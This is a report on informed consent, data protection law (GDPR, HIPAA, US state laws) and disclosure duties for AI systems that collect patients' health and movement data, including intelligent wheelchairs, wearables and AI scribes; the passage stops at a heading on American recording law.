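# Consent, data minimisation and fairness in AI systems that collect patients' health and movement data

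## What these systems collect and which data protection laws cover it

Assistive and clinical AI systems are devices and programs that use artificial intelligence to help patients move, monitor them for accidents and changes in their condition, or write up what they tell their doctors. Examples include a powered wheelchair that steers itself around furniture and a wristband that counts steps after a stroke. These systems use health data, meaning personal data about someone's physical or mental health, including what others can infer about it. Many also use mobility data, which can mean data about how a body moves or about where a person goes.

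Law and medical ethics provide safeguards for such data. Informed consent is a voluntary agreement by a person who has the capacity to decide and has understood the relevant information. Data minimisation is the rule that personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. Algorithmic fairness concerns how a system's errors, benefits and burdens are distributed across groups of patients, judged by a stated measure. These safeguards can conflict. For example, a developer checking whether a fall detector works equally well for patients of every ethnic origin has to collect data on their ethnic origin, which minimisation would normally exclude.

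### The main kinds of system

Intelligent wheelchairs carry the most sensors. Nunnelley, Goldenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Machine MD*, describe a research chair at the Université de Sherbrooke in Quebec. One sensor measures wheel speed, two laser scanners (LiDAR) measure the distance to objects all around the chair, and two forward-facing depth cameras detect obstacles. Software merges these readings into an occupancy grid, essentially a floor plan. The chair has no GPS, does not store what the user enters on the joystick or touchscreen, and can drive without transmitting any data. However, François Ferland, one of the developers, acknowledged that the raw readings would be enough to build an accurate 3D model of a home and the people in it. His team has also tried a helmet that measures brain activity. It failed to steer the chair accurately, and the team is now exploring whether the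 signal could slow the chair when the user is stressed or afraid.

A research chair described in *Design and Implementation of an Interactive System for Service Robot Control* recognises its user's face through a tablet camera. LUCI, a commercial add-on for powered wheelchairs, combines radar, sensor and camera data to prevent collisions and falls off kerbs, according to UAB's *Birmingham-area sixth grader among the first in the country*. The trade magazine Mobility Management reports that if the chair tips over, LUCI texts an alert and the chair's location to a relative.

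Many exoskeletons and rehabilitation robots use joint movement, motion sensors or the electrical activity of muscles to estimate what the patient is trying to do, and then adjust how much they help. In *Ethical Horizons in Robotic Rehabilitation*, Calabrò (2025) calls such machines mobile data platforms. They continuously record movement, force and physiological signals, and the records can later be used to retrain algorithms or develop commercial products.

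Most wrist sensors contain an accelerometer, which measures changes in speed, and often a gyroscope, which measures rotation. Software uses these readings to track steps, activity and sleep, and many devices also measure heart rate (Radanliev, 2025, *Privacy, ethics, transparency, and accountability in AI systems for wearable devices*). Sensor insoles measure pressure under the foot, which software can use to work out the timing and symmetry of each step.

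A wearable fall detector typically calls a carer or an alarm centre when it detects a jolt followed by stillness. Other systems monitor the home. Camden Council in London planned a pilot that applies AI to readings from door, light and other home sensors for people who live alone, particularly those at risk of falls. These readings are ambiguous because a visitor can trigger a door sensor and cloudy weather can change the light. Location trackers for people with dementia usually combine GPS with a mobile connection and alert a relative when the wearer leaves an agreed area.

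AI scribes record a consultation and draft the clinical note from it, often on a vendor's servers. The recording captures whoever speaks, including a spouse who came along. Martinez-Martin, Luo and colleagues (2020) note in *Ethical issues in using ambient intelligence in health-care settings* that cameras and microphones in hospitals and homes also pick up staff, visitors and family as well as the patient.

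### How a body moves and where it goes

Data on how a body moves cover gait, posture, falls and the use of each limb. Data on where a person goes cover addresses, routes and times. The sensors and risks differ, but one device can collect both kinds of data. *Smart Wheelchair and Sensor System for Tracking Performance and Accessibility* describes a wheelchair with gyroscopes on the wheels, a pressure mat on the seat and GPS. Location can be sensitive even on a very small scale. Tess Sheldon, a law professor who took part in the workshop on the Sherbrooke chair, worried that others might track when a disabled person last went to the fridge and intervene against that person's wishes.

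Movement can reveal a diagnosis because many diseases change it in characteristic ways. *Personalised Medicine ∙ Leveraging the Potential of Digital Technology for Personalised Medicine* (Bontridder, Hähnel and colleagues, 2024) reports on a project that combined data from more than 1,000 patients in Germany, France and Luxembourg. Voice and video recordings distinguished people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people well enough that the team thinks they could support earlier diagnosis. Readings from a gait sensor correlated well with traditional symptom questionnaires. A gait recording does not amount to a diagnosis, because telling patients from healthy volunteers is easier than finding one disease in a general population, where people walk slowly for many reasons. But the voice result suggests that an AI scribe's audio file may contain health data that nobody mentioned.

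Location data can suggest why someone is receiving care, even without a medical model to analyse it. If a wheelchair stops at a stroke rehabilitation unit every Tuesday morning, anyone with the route and a map can guess that its user is being treated after a stroke.

### One patient's data

One example is a 67-year-old woman who had a stroke four months ago that weakened her left arm and leg. She walks short distances indoors with a stick and uses an intelligent powered wheelchair for longer ones. A sensor on her left wrist counts her steps and records how much she moves the weak arm. She is fictional, but the details about her wheelchair are based on documents from a real manufacturer and a real health authority.

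Therapists have good reason to want wrist data from stroke patients, because a clinic visit doesn't show how much they use the affected hand at home. Researchers in stroke rehabilitation distinguish capacity, what a patient can do in the clinic, from performance, what she does at home. *Accelerometry and the Capacity–Performance Gap* describes the difference between them as well recognised, and it can be large. *Combined Individual Experience and Accelerometry Measurement of Upper Limb Use* cites a study in which 52% of stroke survivors did not use the affected hand for daily activities at home, although they had shown in the clinic that they could.

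The same data can reveal a patient's condition to others who obtain them. People who have had a stroke generally take about half as many steps a day as people who have not, according to *Self-Reported Acceptance of a Wearable Activity Monitor in Persons With Stroke*. A low count by itself could mean a desk job or a week of flu, but combined with a record of one arm that hardly moves, it makes a stroke a fairly obvious guess. Step counts also carry information about more than walking. In *A Novel Approach to Characterizing Patterns of Real-World Upper-Extremity Use During Walking*, patients wore sensors on both wrists and ankles day and night for a week, and of the factors the researchers tested, step count best predicted how much they used their arms.

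The Sherbrooke wheelchair can keep all its data on board, but a connected commercial chair has to send some out because remote servicing is part of the product. Permobil, a Swedish manufacturer, says its MyPermobil service processes battery, charging, driving, seating, odometer and fault data. GPS starts only after the user gives explicit consent. In *Fleet Management and QuickConfig*, its notice for the software that clinics and dealers use, Permobil adds that it collects the history of seating positions, and that both it and the service provider receive the location once GPS is on. Microsoft hosts the data on its Azure cloud, and the American company Okta manages logins to the fleet software.

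Region Örebro län's *Information om molntjänst kopplat till elrullstol från Permobil* (2025), a leaflet from a Swedish regional authority, explains that the region's assistive devices centre registers itself as the user in Permobil's system. Permobil therefore sees how somebody uses and charges the powered wheelchair but, according to the region, cannot connect this data with the patient. The centre can make that connection, and may contact the patient if the chair reports a fault. This is pseudonymisation, which means replacing identifiers so that only someone with separately held information can identify the person. It depends on Permobil not getting the patient's name another way, but a patient who sets up the MyPermobil app herself gives the company her name, email address and country along with the chair's serial number.

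Her clinic may see the data too. An older Permobil notice, *How Do We Use Your Information?*, describes giving clinics feedback, with the patient's explicit consent, on how and when she uses powered tilt, recline and leg rests. Clinicians care about this because changing position helps to prevent pressure injuries. The wrist sensor's data usually travels separately, from the device to her phone, then to the sensor company's cloud and then to her therapist.

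Finally, companies use the data to develop products and, potentially, to train AI models. Permobil tells users that it keeps anonymised technical data for research and development even after they disconnect the chair, and that it uses personal data for development only case by case, with specific consent. In its general *Privacy Notice*, it says it may also share anonymised or pseudonymised data with health institutions, researchers and non-profits. Training can also let people see patients' recordings whom the patients would not expect. Martinez-Martin and colleagues explain that most systems learn from examples labelled by hand, so a person looks through the raw recordings and marks, for example, each time a patient gets out of bed. Sometimes that person works for an outside contractor.

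### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identified or identifiable person, whether a hospital, a wheelchair manufacturer or an app company handles it. The main duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. Permobil, a wheelchair manufacturer, says it can be either, depending on the circumstances.

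Article 6 requires a controller to have a lawful basis for each use of personal data. There are six:

- the person's consent
- a contract with the person
- a legal obligation
- the protection of someone's life
- a public task
- the legitimate interests of the controller or someone else, unless the person's own rights and interests outweigh them

That is enough for ordinary data such as a delivery address, but Article 9 prohibits the use of special category data unless the controller also meets one of a separate list of conditions. Special category data include health data, ethnic origin and biometric data used to identify a person. The best-known condition is explicit consent. Others cover health care by professionals with a duty of secrecy, public health purposes such as the safety of medical devices, and scientific research, mostly on terms that EU or national law sets.

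A hospital does not necessarily need a stroke patient's consent under the GDPR to store her step count. A public hospital can often rely on its public task under Article 6 and on the health care condition under Article 9. Separate rules govern her consent to treatment. An app company that employs no clinicians will find the health care condition much harder to use, so it will most likely rely on explicit consent.

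In its notice, Permobil cites a legal obligation and its contract with the user for processing technical telemetry, which includes seating data. Both are Article 6 bases, and the notice names no Article 9 condition for any processing. The company may not regard seating records as health data, or it may rely on a condition it does not state. The omission matters if the records are health data, because neither a contract with a manufacturer nor legitimate interests satisfies Article 9.

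The GDPR treats a step count as health data if it reveals something about a person's health status, and that depends on the setting. A count in a stroke clinic's file clearly does. The same number in a fitness app reveals much less by itself, though a year of counts showing a sudden drop and a slow recovery reveals a good deal.

In October 2026 EU governments agreed a negotiating position on a package that would amend the GDPR, and they will next negotiate with the European Parliament. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data and set out standards for pseudonymisation, which would directly affect arrangements like the one in Örebro. The EU AI Act adds separate duties for high-risk systems, which Calabrò says include AI in rehabilitation robots.

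### What American law leaves out

The best-known US medical privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), applies to healthcare providers, health plans, the clearinghouses that process claims, and the contractors these organisations hire. Whether it protects health data therefore depends on who holds the data. For example, the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School explains that HIPAA protects a prescription list held by a pharmacy, but not the same list in an app that finds discount coupons. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined the coupon company GoodRx $1.5 million after it shared users' prescription and health information with Facebook and Google. HIPAA did not apply to GoodRx. The FTC used consumer protection law, because the company had promised not to share the data.

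Whether HIPAA covers a stroke patient's step count depends on how she gets the sensor. If an American hospital gives her a wrist sensor and stores the readings in her record, HIPAA covers the hospital, and it also covers the sensor company for the work it does on the hospital's behalf. If she buys the same sensor in a shop and opens her own account, HIPAA covers neither the company nor the count. Her data is then protected only by the company's privacy policy, the FTC and any state law that applies. Company wording can blur this distinction. The makers of LUCI, in Mobility Management (2021), call their portal "HIPAA-secure", which describes how they protect the data but does not settle whether HIPAA binds them.

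| Where the step count is | In the EU | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital record | GDPR, Articles 6 and 9 | HIPAA |
| Cloud of a company working for the hospital | GDPR, with the company as processor | HIPAA, with the company as contractor |
| App the patient chose herself | GDPR, with Article 9 if the count reveals her health | Usually no HIPAA; FTC and some state laws |
| Phone of a relative who helps her | Usually outside the GDPR, as a household matter | No HIPAA |

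A count can also move from the first row to the third when a patient transfers hospital records to an independent app. HIPAA still covers the hospital's copy but generally not the app's. In November 2026 the US health department issued a final rule that cuts the time providers have to answer patients' requests for their records to 15 days and makes transfers to personal health apps free, according to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026).

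The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule, updated in 2024, still requires companies not covered by HIPAA to report certain breaches of health records. In 2026 the FTC withdrew an earlier policy statement on health apps and connected devices because, according to its *Rescission of Policy Statement*, the rule had superseded it.

A Senate bill would go further by directing the health department to write privacy and security requirements for health apps and wearable platforms that HIPAA generally does not cover, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act*. The original version mentioned step counts by name. It would have required companies to tell users in advance that HIPAA would not protect such data and to let them opt out, as JD Supra's *Senator Cassidy Introduces Sweeping Health Privacy Bill* explains. The committee removed that duty, according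 to *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, a comparison of the two texts by Sahha, a health data company. The committee also added to the bill precise location data that could suggest someone is seeking health care, so a record of the wheelchair's Tuesday trips might qualify for protection even though the bill no longer requires a warning about the step count. The bill has been on the Senate's calendar since 4 August 2026 and is not law.

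## What patients must be told and what makes consent valid

A signature on a form is evidence of consent, but it does not make the consent valid. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, list four core elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntary choice and authorisation. Lawyers and ethicists usually add capacity, because the rest means little if a person cannot make the decision. If a therapist offers a stroke patient an intelligent wheelchair, the five elements look like this:

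- Disclosure: the therapist tells her what the chair does, what it records and what could go wrong.
- Understanding: she can explain in her own words, for instance, that the chair may stop when she did not ask it to.
- Capacity: she can take in the information, weigh it and communicate a choice. A stroke or dementia can impair this, sometimes only for certain decisions.
- Voluntariness: nobody pressures her, and she could realistically say no.
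- Authorisation: she actually gives permission, which is more than failing to object.

Clinicians cannot assume that patients understand AI. Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller surveyed 55 patients in the waiting room of an English fracture clinic for *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (2026). Forty had heard of AI in healthcare, but only six said they understood very well how AI scribes work.

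### Four agreements that are easy to confuse

A wheelchair user may face four separate agreements that the law treats differently, though patients and clinicians often speak of them as a single "consent to AI".

| Agreement to | Example | When the law requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Starting a walking programme | Nearly always, except in some emergencies or when the patient lacks capacity |
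| Research | Letting a university test new steering software on her | Usually, and an ethics committee normally reviews the study too |
| Data processing | Letting the manufacturer collect her location | Only if the organisation relies on consent rather than another legal basis |
| Being recorded | Letting an AI scribe listen to her appointment | Depends on the country or state |

A patient's consent to one thing does not cover another. Accepting a wheelchair does not give its manufacturer permission to train an AI model on her routes. Even if a European hospital can lawfully store her step count without consent, it still needs her consent to treat her. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report*, written for colorectal surgeons in the UK, therefore recommends a layered consent form that records separate decisions on treatment, data use and the development of AI tools. Lawrence and colleagues also advise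 clinics to keep consent to AI scribes out of the general treatment form.

The line between research and ordinary care is less clear than the table suggests. Lawrence and colleagues studied an early trial of AI scribes at NYU Langone Health, a large hospital system in New York. Under the medical school's rules, the work counted as quality improvement, not research on human subjects, so it did not need approval from the ethics board. Clinicians still asked each patient for verbal permission to use the scribe, but patients can help a hospital test new technology in this way without being asked to join a study.

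### When refusing means losing care

Many clinics ask patients to sign forms about billing, data security and other institutional matters before anyone discusses treatment. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, call this "front-door consent". Patients must accept everything or go without care at that clinic, and they rarely read or understand the forms. Spector-Bagdady and London consider such consent coerced and often unwitting.

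Equipment can create the same problem. Suppose a manufacturer supplied its wheelchair only to people who agreed to all its data collection. For someone who can walk only short distances indoors, refusing would mean giving up most trips outside. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, and it may not be if a company makes its service conditional on data that the service does not need. Under the regulation's preamble, consent is also doubtful when given to a public authority that holds much more power than the person, which is one reason public hospitals tend to use other legal bases.

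Permobil's opt-in for GPS is closer to a real choice. The company does not rely on consent to collect technical data, so asking users to "agree" to that collection would wrongly suggest that it depends on their consent.

Patients can also feel social pressure to consent. One doctor in the New York study asked who wants to say no "to their doctor to their face", but also worried that people agree to forms before an appointment without reading them. A patient suggested having the front desk ask instead. Some clinicians preferred to ask just before starting the recording because they thought that would feel more transparent. Lawrence and colleagues recommend informing patients before the visit, then asking again in the room.

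*Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery* advises clinicians to tell families that they can decline an AI tool and still receive usual care. Clinicians can keep that promise only if usual care is available without the tool. Spector-Bagdady and London give the example of software built into hospital records that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients and clinicians typically cannot opt out of it. Asking for consent would add nothing, so they argue that patients must instead be protected by evidence that the tool is safe, effective and fair. Consent should be sought when patients have a real choice, but it cannot justify using a tool that fails those standards.

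### What a reasonable patient would want to know

A clinician cannot tell a patient everything, so courts need a test for what must be disclosed. Many require clinicians to disclose material facts, meaning those a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant when deciding whether to accept a treatment. The leading American case is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), about a surgeon who had not mentioned a small risk of paralysis. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire* (2015), the UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test and said doctors must also disclose anything they know, or should know, would matter to the particular patient. Some US states still go by what a reasonable doctor would disclose.

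Whether information is material always depends on the decision the patient is making. A stroke patient deciding whether to use a chair that brakes by itself would want to know that software controls the brakes and how often it fails, because a failure could send her off a kerb. A harder case is a therapist who uses AI to analyse her gait and then recommends a more demanding walking programme. The risk of falling during the exercises is material whether or not AI was involved, but she might reasonably trust the recommendation less if the developers had tested their software mainly on people who had never had a stroke. No reasonable patient would decide differently on learning that AI had only corrected the spelling in her appointment letter.

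*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* suggests questions for the cases in between, such as whether the output reaches the patient, whether it changes the recommendation and whether it introduces an uncertain risk.

Courts have hardly begun to apply this test to AI. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, says there is little case law and that existing doctrine does not necessarily require doctors to disclose AI use in most cases. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a 2026 note in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues for a broader duty. Courts already treat it as relevant when a different surgeon operates, a trainee takes part or an outside firm reads a scan, and the note argues that patients should likewise know when AI has meaningfully shaped a diagnosis.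 Its proposed rule would not give patients a veto over AI or a right to a technical explanation.

### Deciding which tools to mention

A hospital may run dozens of AI tools, so clinics need something more practical than a legal test. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and her colleagues Danton Char and Sonnet Xu proposed a framework in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025. They start from surveys, quoted in Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), in which 60% of US adults expected to feel uneasy if their doctor relied on AI and 63% strongly wanted to be notified of its use in their care. But doctors do not usually discuss older decision aids, such as automatic readers of heart tracings, even though these affect treatment.

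Mello and her colleagues reject disclosing every tool, which could overwhelm patients and erode their trust. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, their framework rests on two factors: the risk that the tool will cause physical harm, and how far the patient can act on what she learns. Applied to a stroke patient's care, these factors might sort tools as follows:

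| Tool | Physical risk | What she can do if told | Likely approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that schedules appointments | Very low | Very little | No individual notice |
| Sepsis warning in hospital records | High | Little, since staff cannot switch it off for one patient | Public information about the tool and strict testing |
| AI scribe | Usually low, though an error in the note can affect treatment | Decline it, or check the note | Tell her and let her decline |
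| Software that recommends how hard to train a weak leg | Moderate | Ask for the therapist's own assessment | Tell her, and ask for consent if it would substantially change her programme |

Even where a clinic does not need to tell each patient about its use of AI, Mello and her colleagues want healthcare organisations to be open about the AI they use and to involve patients in governing it.

This scheme is limited to tools under human oversight, so it fits an intelligent wheelchair poorly. No clinician checks each braking decision. Kusterbeck, writing for the medical publisher Relias Media, describes an earlier framework based on how autonomous a tool is, whether it changes the care plan and how much clinical risk it adds. Under that framework, patients should give informed consent beforehand if a tool makes decisions separately from people. This seems a better starting point for a chair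 that can steer itself.

### The case against a general duty to disclose

Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues that doctors do nothing wrong by not telling patients they use machine learning tools. He considers four possible grounds for a duty to disclose and thinks each fails. His claim covers software that informs a clinician's decision and does not keep learning after approval. It does not cover machines that deliver treatment, such as surgical robots, so it would not justify silence about a self-steering wheelchair. He also accepts that telling patients may sometimes be wise.

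The best-known argument for telling patients about medical AI is that it carries risks. It can perform badly in a new hospital, work less well for some ethnic groups or be misled by deliberately manipulated data. Hatherley replies that the danger from manipulated data is exaggerated, and that no one asks doctors to warn patients about ransomware, which has shut down operating theatres. If a tool is unreliable, Hatherley argues, the hospital should fix it, restrict it or stop using it instead of asking the patient to accept the risk. Hatherley's response to the concern about bias is that doctors have prejudices too and do not disclose them.

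He then considers a right to refuse AI, which the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm base on patients' rational concerns about where AI might lead society. Hatherley thinks this argument would justify too many rights of refusal, because patients also have rational concerns about managed care, the American system in which insurers control costs and access, yet cannot opt out of it. Such a right would also require hospitals to maintain separate equipment without AI.

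Hatherley argues against materiality with a comparison from the law professor I. Glenn Cohen. A doctor's advice draws on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and her last 30 patients, and nobody expects her to list them. He also argues that patients' reactions alone can't settle what a doctor must disclose. Even if many patients in a homophobic society would refuse a gay doctor, doctors would not be obliged to reveal their sexuality. He knew of no evidence that people avoid doctors who use algorithms, as opposed to avoiding the algorithms themselves.

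The remaining ground for disclosure is autonomy, because some tools have values built in. Hatherley's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how long they were likely to extend life, although some patients care more about quality of life. He answers that textbooks contain values too, and that the doctor can still discuss the options with the patient. If the software's reasoning is opaque, telling patients about its use will not make that reasoning clearer. He fears that disclosure would give hospitals and developers a way to avoid blame when they use a bad tool.

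*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, a 2026 interview-based study, disputes the comparison between using AI and consulting a colleague or a textbook. AI tools have an uneven record of clinical benefit, their outputs often cannot be explained, and they typically prompt an action. Hospitals tend to push them on clinicians who never asked for them. The study also reports that patients say they want to know, and gives this more weight than hypothetical harms from telling them. Hatherley's point about prejudice shows that such a preference is not enough by itself. However, unlike a doctor's sexuality, the software she uses may affect the quality of her advice.

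His answer on risk is strongest for hospitals that test their tools properly. He concedes that reducing the risks depends on regulators, hospitals and others spending the time and money to do it. If they haven't, the patient bears a risk she doesn't know about. Telling her would let her ask for a second opinion, though it would not make the tool acceptable.

Patients disagree about whether they want to be told when AI is used in their care. One man interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* compared his doctor to a plumber, whose tools were none of his business. Another wanted to know whether AI had influenced his doctor's opinion. In the English fracture clinic, 28 patients wanted to be told about an AI scribe, 13 didn't mind and 13 preferred not to be told.

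*Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* gives more weight to a patient's objection to an outside company receiving their health information than to a general objection to how the doctor thinks. By that standard, doctors should tell patients about an AI scribe that sends their information to an outside company, even if it never influences a diagnosis.

### What happens when patients learn more

Lawrence and colleagues measured how much such information matters. They invited 34 clinicians who had tried AI scribes at NYU Langone, and 18 agreed to take part. The researchers watched them ask patients for permission and interviewed them afterwards. They also used a commercial research app to recruit 103 NYU Langone patients who reported previous experience with an AI scribe. These patients received $30 for a 60-minute survey about their real appointments and hypothetical situations.

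The survey used two versions of a consent request. The brief version gave basic information about the technology, and 84 patients (81.6%) agreed to it. The expanded version described the AI features, how the data would be stored and the involvement of companies, and 57 patients (55.3%) agreed to it, almost a third fewer.

Patients' other answers suggest why. Sixty-one patients did not want the vendor to have their data. Nearly all thought it important to know how the audio would be used, where it would go and who could listen to it. About half said they would censor themselves when discussing illegal activity, and about a third when discussing mental health.

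A sample of 103 has a margin of error of roughly eight to ten percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 26 points. But the study cannot show which detail put people off, because the expanded text added several at once. It also doesn't give a reliable refusal rate for other places, because it involved one health system and only English speakers, and more than four-fifths of the patients had a college degree or postgraduate education. Their average age was 37, and only three gave an age of 60 or over, so the results reveal little about a 67-year-old recovering from a stroke. In the English clinic, 8 of the 21 respondents aged 60 or over preferred that doctors not use an AI scribe at all, but that sample is also very small.

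Agreement in a survey also differs from agreement in a consulting room. Lawrence and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 2.5 million uses of AI scribes at the Californian health system Kaiser Permanente. Fewer than 0.5% of patients refused after seeing a sign or hearing a standard explanation. Compared with survey respondents, these patients may have been more comfortable, less informed or less willing to disappoint their doctor, and it is impossible to tell which from the refusal rate. The New York study does establish that a high rate of agreement to a short request is poor evidence that patients accept what happens to their data.

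### What patients know and what doctors use

Many patients are not sure whether AI is used in their care. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. Only 16% said a healthcare provider had used AI in their care, 37% said none had and 46% were unsure. Yet 72% considered it extremely or very important for providers to tell them. The share who wanted to know was 81% for AI that analyses scans, 72% for AI that takes notes and 56% for AI that schedules appointments. Some 53% felt they had little or no say in the use of AI in their care.

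Doctors report far more AI in their practices. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) puts "awareness or use" at 81%, which includes the 72% who had brought at least one of 17 listed uses into their practice and another 9% who were unsure which of these tools their practice offered.

Pew asked people about their own care, while the association asked doctors about their practice, so the gap between 16% and 81% does not measure how many patients do not know that AI is used in their care. The most common use among doctors, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care, which a patient might not count as AI in her care. Only 28% used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 17% for help with diagnosis. A doctor may also use a tool for only a few patients. Pew's 46% is more informative because it does not depend on how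 anyone defines use.

The two groups also have different priorities. The association asked doctors which of seven regulatory measures would most increase their trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it. Clear rules on liability came first, new consent rules second to last, and new rules on informing patients last.

### Where American states require disclosure

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on medical AI. Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that 22 states had enacted 33 laws on AI in healthcare by the end of July 2026. Many of these laws concern chatbots or insurers, but a few require clinicians to tell patients about AI or ask their permission.

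Texas has the broadest disclosure duty. Providers there must clearly disclose AI in services related to diagnosis or treatment, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*. A separate Texas law on health records, which covers AI used for diagnosis, took effect in September 2025 (Pierce, 2025, *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*). California's rule covers messages that generative AI writes to patients about clinical matters, and AI Law Wiki's *California AB 3030* describes what those messages must include. The rule does not apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.

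Newer laws mostly cover recording and mental health. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) is the table's source for most of them, and *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) is the source for Arizona.

| State | Situation | What the patient must receive | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Generative AI writes a clinical message | A disclaimer and instructions for reaching a person | 1 January 2025 |
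| Texas | AI contributes to diagnosis or treatment | Clear disclosure when care begins, with limited emergency exceptions | 1 January 2026 |
| Rhode Island | AI records or documents a visit | Notice | 22 June 2026 |
| Maine | AI records or transcribes a mental health session | Written notice and a request for consent | 29 July 2026 |
| Louisiana | AI records or documents a visit | Notice | 1 August 2026 |
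| Colorado | AI records or transcribes psychotherapy | Written notice and a request for written consent | 12 August 2026 |
| Arizona | A behavioural health service involves AI | A request for informed consent, which the clinician documents | 1 January 2027 |

The American Medical Association also lists 2025 laws in Utah, Illinois and Nevada on AI in health care. In May 2026, however, Colorado narrowed its general AI law and exempted most of what HIPAA-covered organisations do. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 903, a bill on AI in mental health care, on 30 September, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

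What a stroke patient must be told therefore depends on where she lives. A Louisiana clinic has to tell her about its AI scribe, but the state's notice rule does not cover software that analyses her gait. In Texas, the duty probably covers the gait software if her therapist uses it to plan treatment. In many other states, no AI-specific law requires anyone to tell her about either tool, although general recording laws may apply to the scribe, and patients have sued over recordings.

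Disclosure rules also vary within Europe. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* reports that since August 2026 the EU AI Act has required disclosure when a patient interacts directly with an AI system, while Italian law requires it whenever AI is used in a patient's care.

### A notice for the wheelchair user

A sentence such as "we use AI in your care" would satisfy some of these laws without helping a patient decide anything. The paediatric surgery article recommends a plain summary of what a tool is for, how well it performs, its limits and who oversees it. Maine's law adds details that the New York patients also wanted, including how long the clinic keeps a recording and whether anyone uses it for training. For an intelligent wheelchair, a usable notice would fit on a page or two and cover:

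- What the chair does: it slows or stops when its sensors detect an obstacle, and how she can override it.
- The benefit: how many collisions it prevented in tests with people like her, or a plain admission that nobody has tested this.
- What can go wrong: which obstacles the sensors miss, how often the chair stops for no reason, and what to do if it stops on a road.
- What it records: driving, seating, charging and faults, plus her location if she turns on GPS.
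- Who receives the data: the manufacturer, the clinic or the regional equipment centre, how long each keeps it, and whether anyone uses it to develop products or train AI.
- Her choices: what she can refuse, what she would lose by refusing, how to change her mind and whom to call.

The patient must be able to accept or refuse GPS tracking separately, and the same applies to any use of her personal data for product development. If the manufacturer collects other data without relying on consent, the notice should tell her so without asking her to agree. The notice should also give risks as counts, such as the number of obstacles missed in every 100, and state how many people took part in the tests. A clinic may have to press the manufacturer for these numbers. California will make this easier for AI that supports clinical decisions. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health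 Care* reports that from January 2027, developers of these products must tell clinics how they evaluated them and what risks of bias they know of.

Her therapist should go through the notice with her and ask her to explain the main points back. Weakness on the left usually means the stroke affected the right side of the brain, and such strokes can leave people unaware of the left half of a page. If a software update later changes how the chair brakes, the clinic should explain the change and, if it alters the risk, ask for her consent again.

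## Consent to being recorded by AI note-taking software

An AI scribe starts collecting data when the doctor presses a button, often in the first minute of an appointment. This can leave the patient less time to think about consent than she would have with a notice about a data-collecting wheelchair, which she can take home.

### From the microphone to the medical record

Suppose the stroke patient and her husband see her doctor about her walking, and the doctor records the visit on a phone. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* describes how this worked in a pilot of DAX Copilot, a scribe made by Nuance. Clinicians confirmed consent with the patient and everyone else present, pressed a button in the records system's phone app to start recording, and stopped at the end of the visit. The software usually produced a draft note in less than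 a minute.

A clinic may ask a patient for consent only once, but her words pass through several stages, and the clinic could offer her a choice at each one.

| Stage | What happens | What the clinic could ask or offer |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | The clinic arranges the visit | Information about the scribe, and a chance to decline in advance |
| Microphone | The doctor starts recording | Whether she and her husband both agree |
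| Transmission | The app sends the audio to the vendor's servers | Whether she accepts an outside company receiving it |
| Transcript and draft | Software turns the speech into text and the text into a note | A pause, or removal of something she has just said |
| Review | The doctor corrects and signs the note | A chance to read it and report errors |
| Retention | The vendor or clinic keeps the audio for a set period | A copy, or early deletion |
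| Product improvement | The vendor may use the material to develop its software | A separate yes or no |

A patient's early choices about recording matter most. If she refuses before it starts, there is no audio to protect. Once the vendor has the audio, she can only ask for its deletion, which does not undo any training already done with it. A clinic that asks for consent only before recording therefore has to explain at the same time what will happen to the audio afterwards, including any use in training, because otherwise the patient has agreed only to note-taking.

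A transcript also contains more than a note. Doctors have traditionally left asides and off-the-record remarks out of the chart, but *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* points out that a full transcript or recording captures them. Lawyers or complaint reviewers could later ask for that transcript or recording. It may also contain information about people who were not in the room, such as a daughter whose drinking the patient mentions in passing.

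Asking everybody for consent is harder when people come and go. Intensive care clinicians interviewed for *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit* noted that specialists and relatives often join a discussion halfway through.

### What American recording law requires

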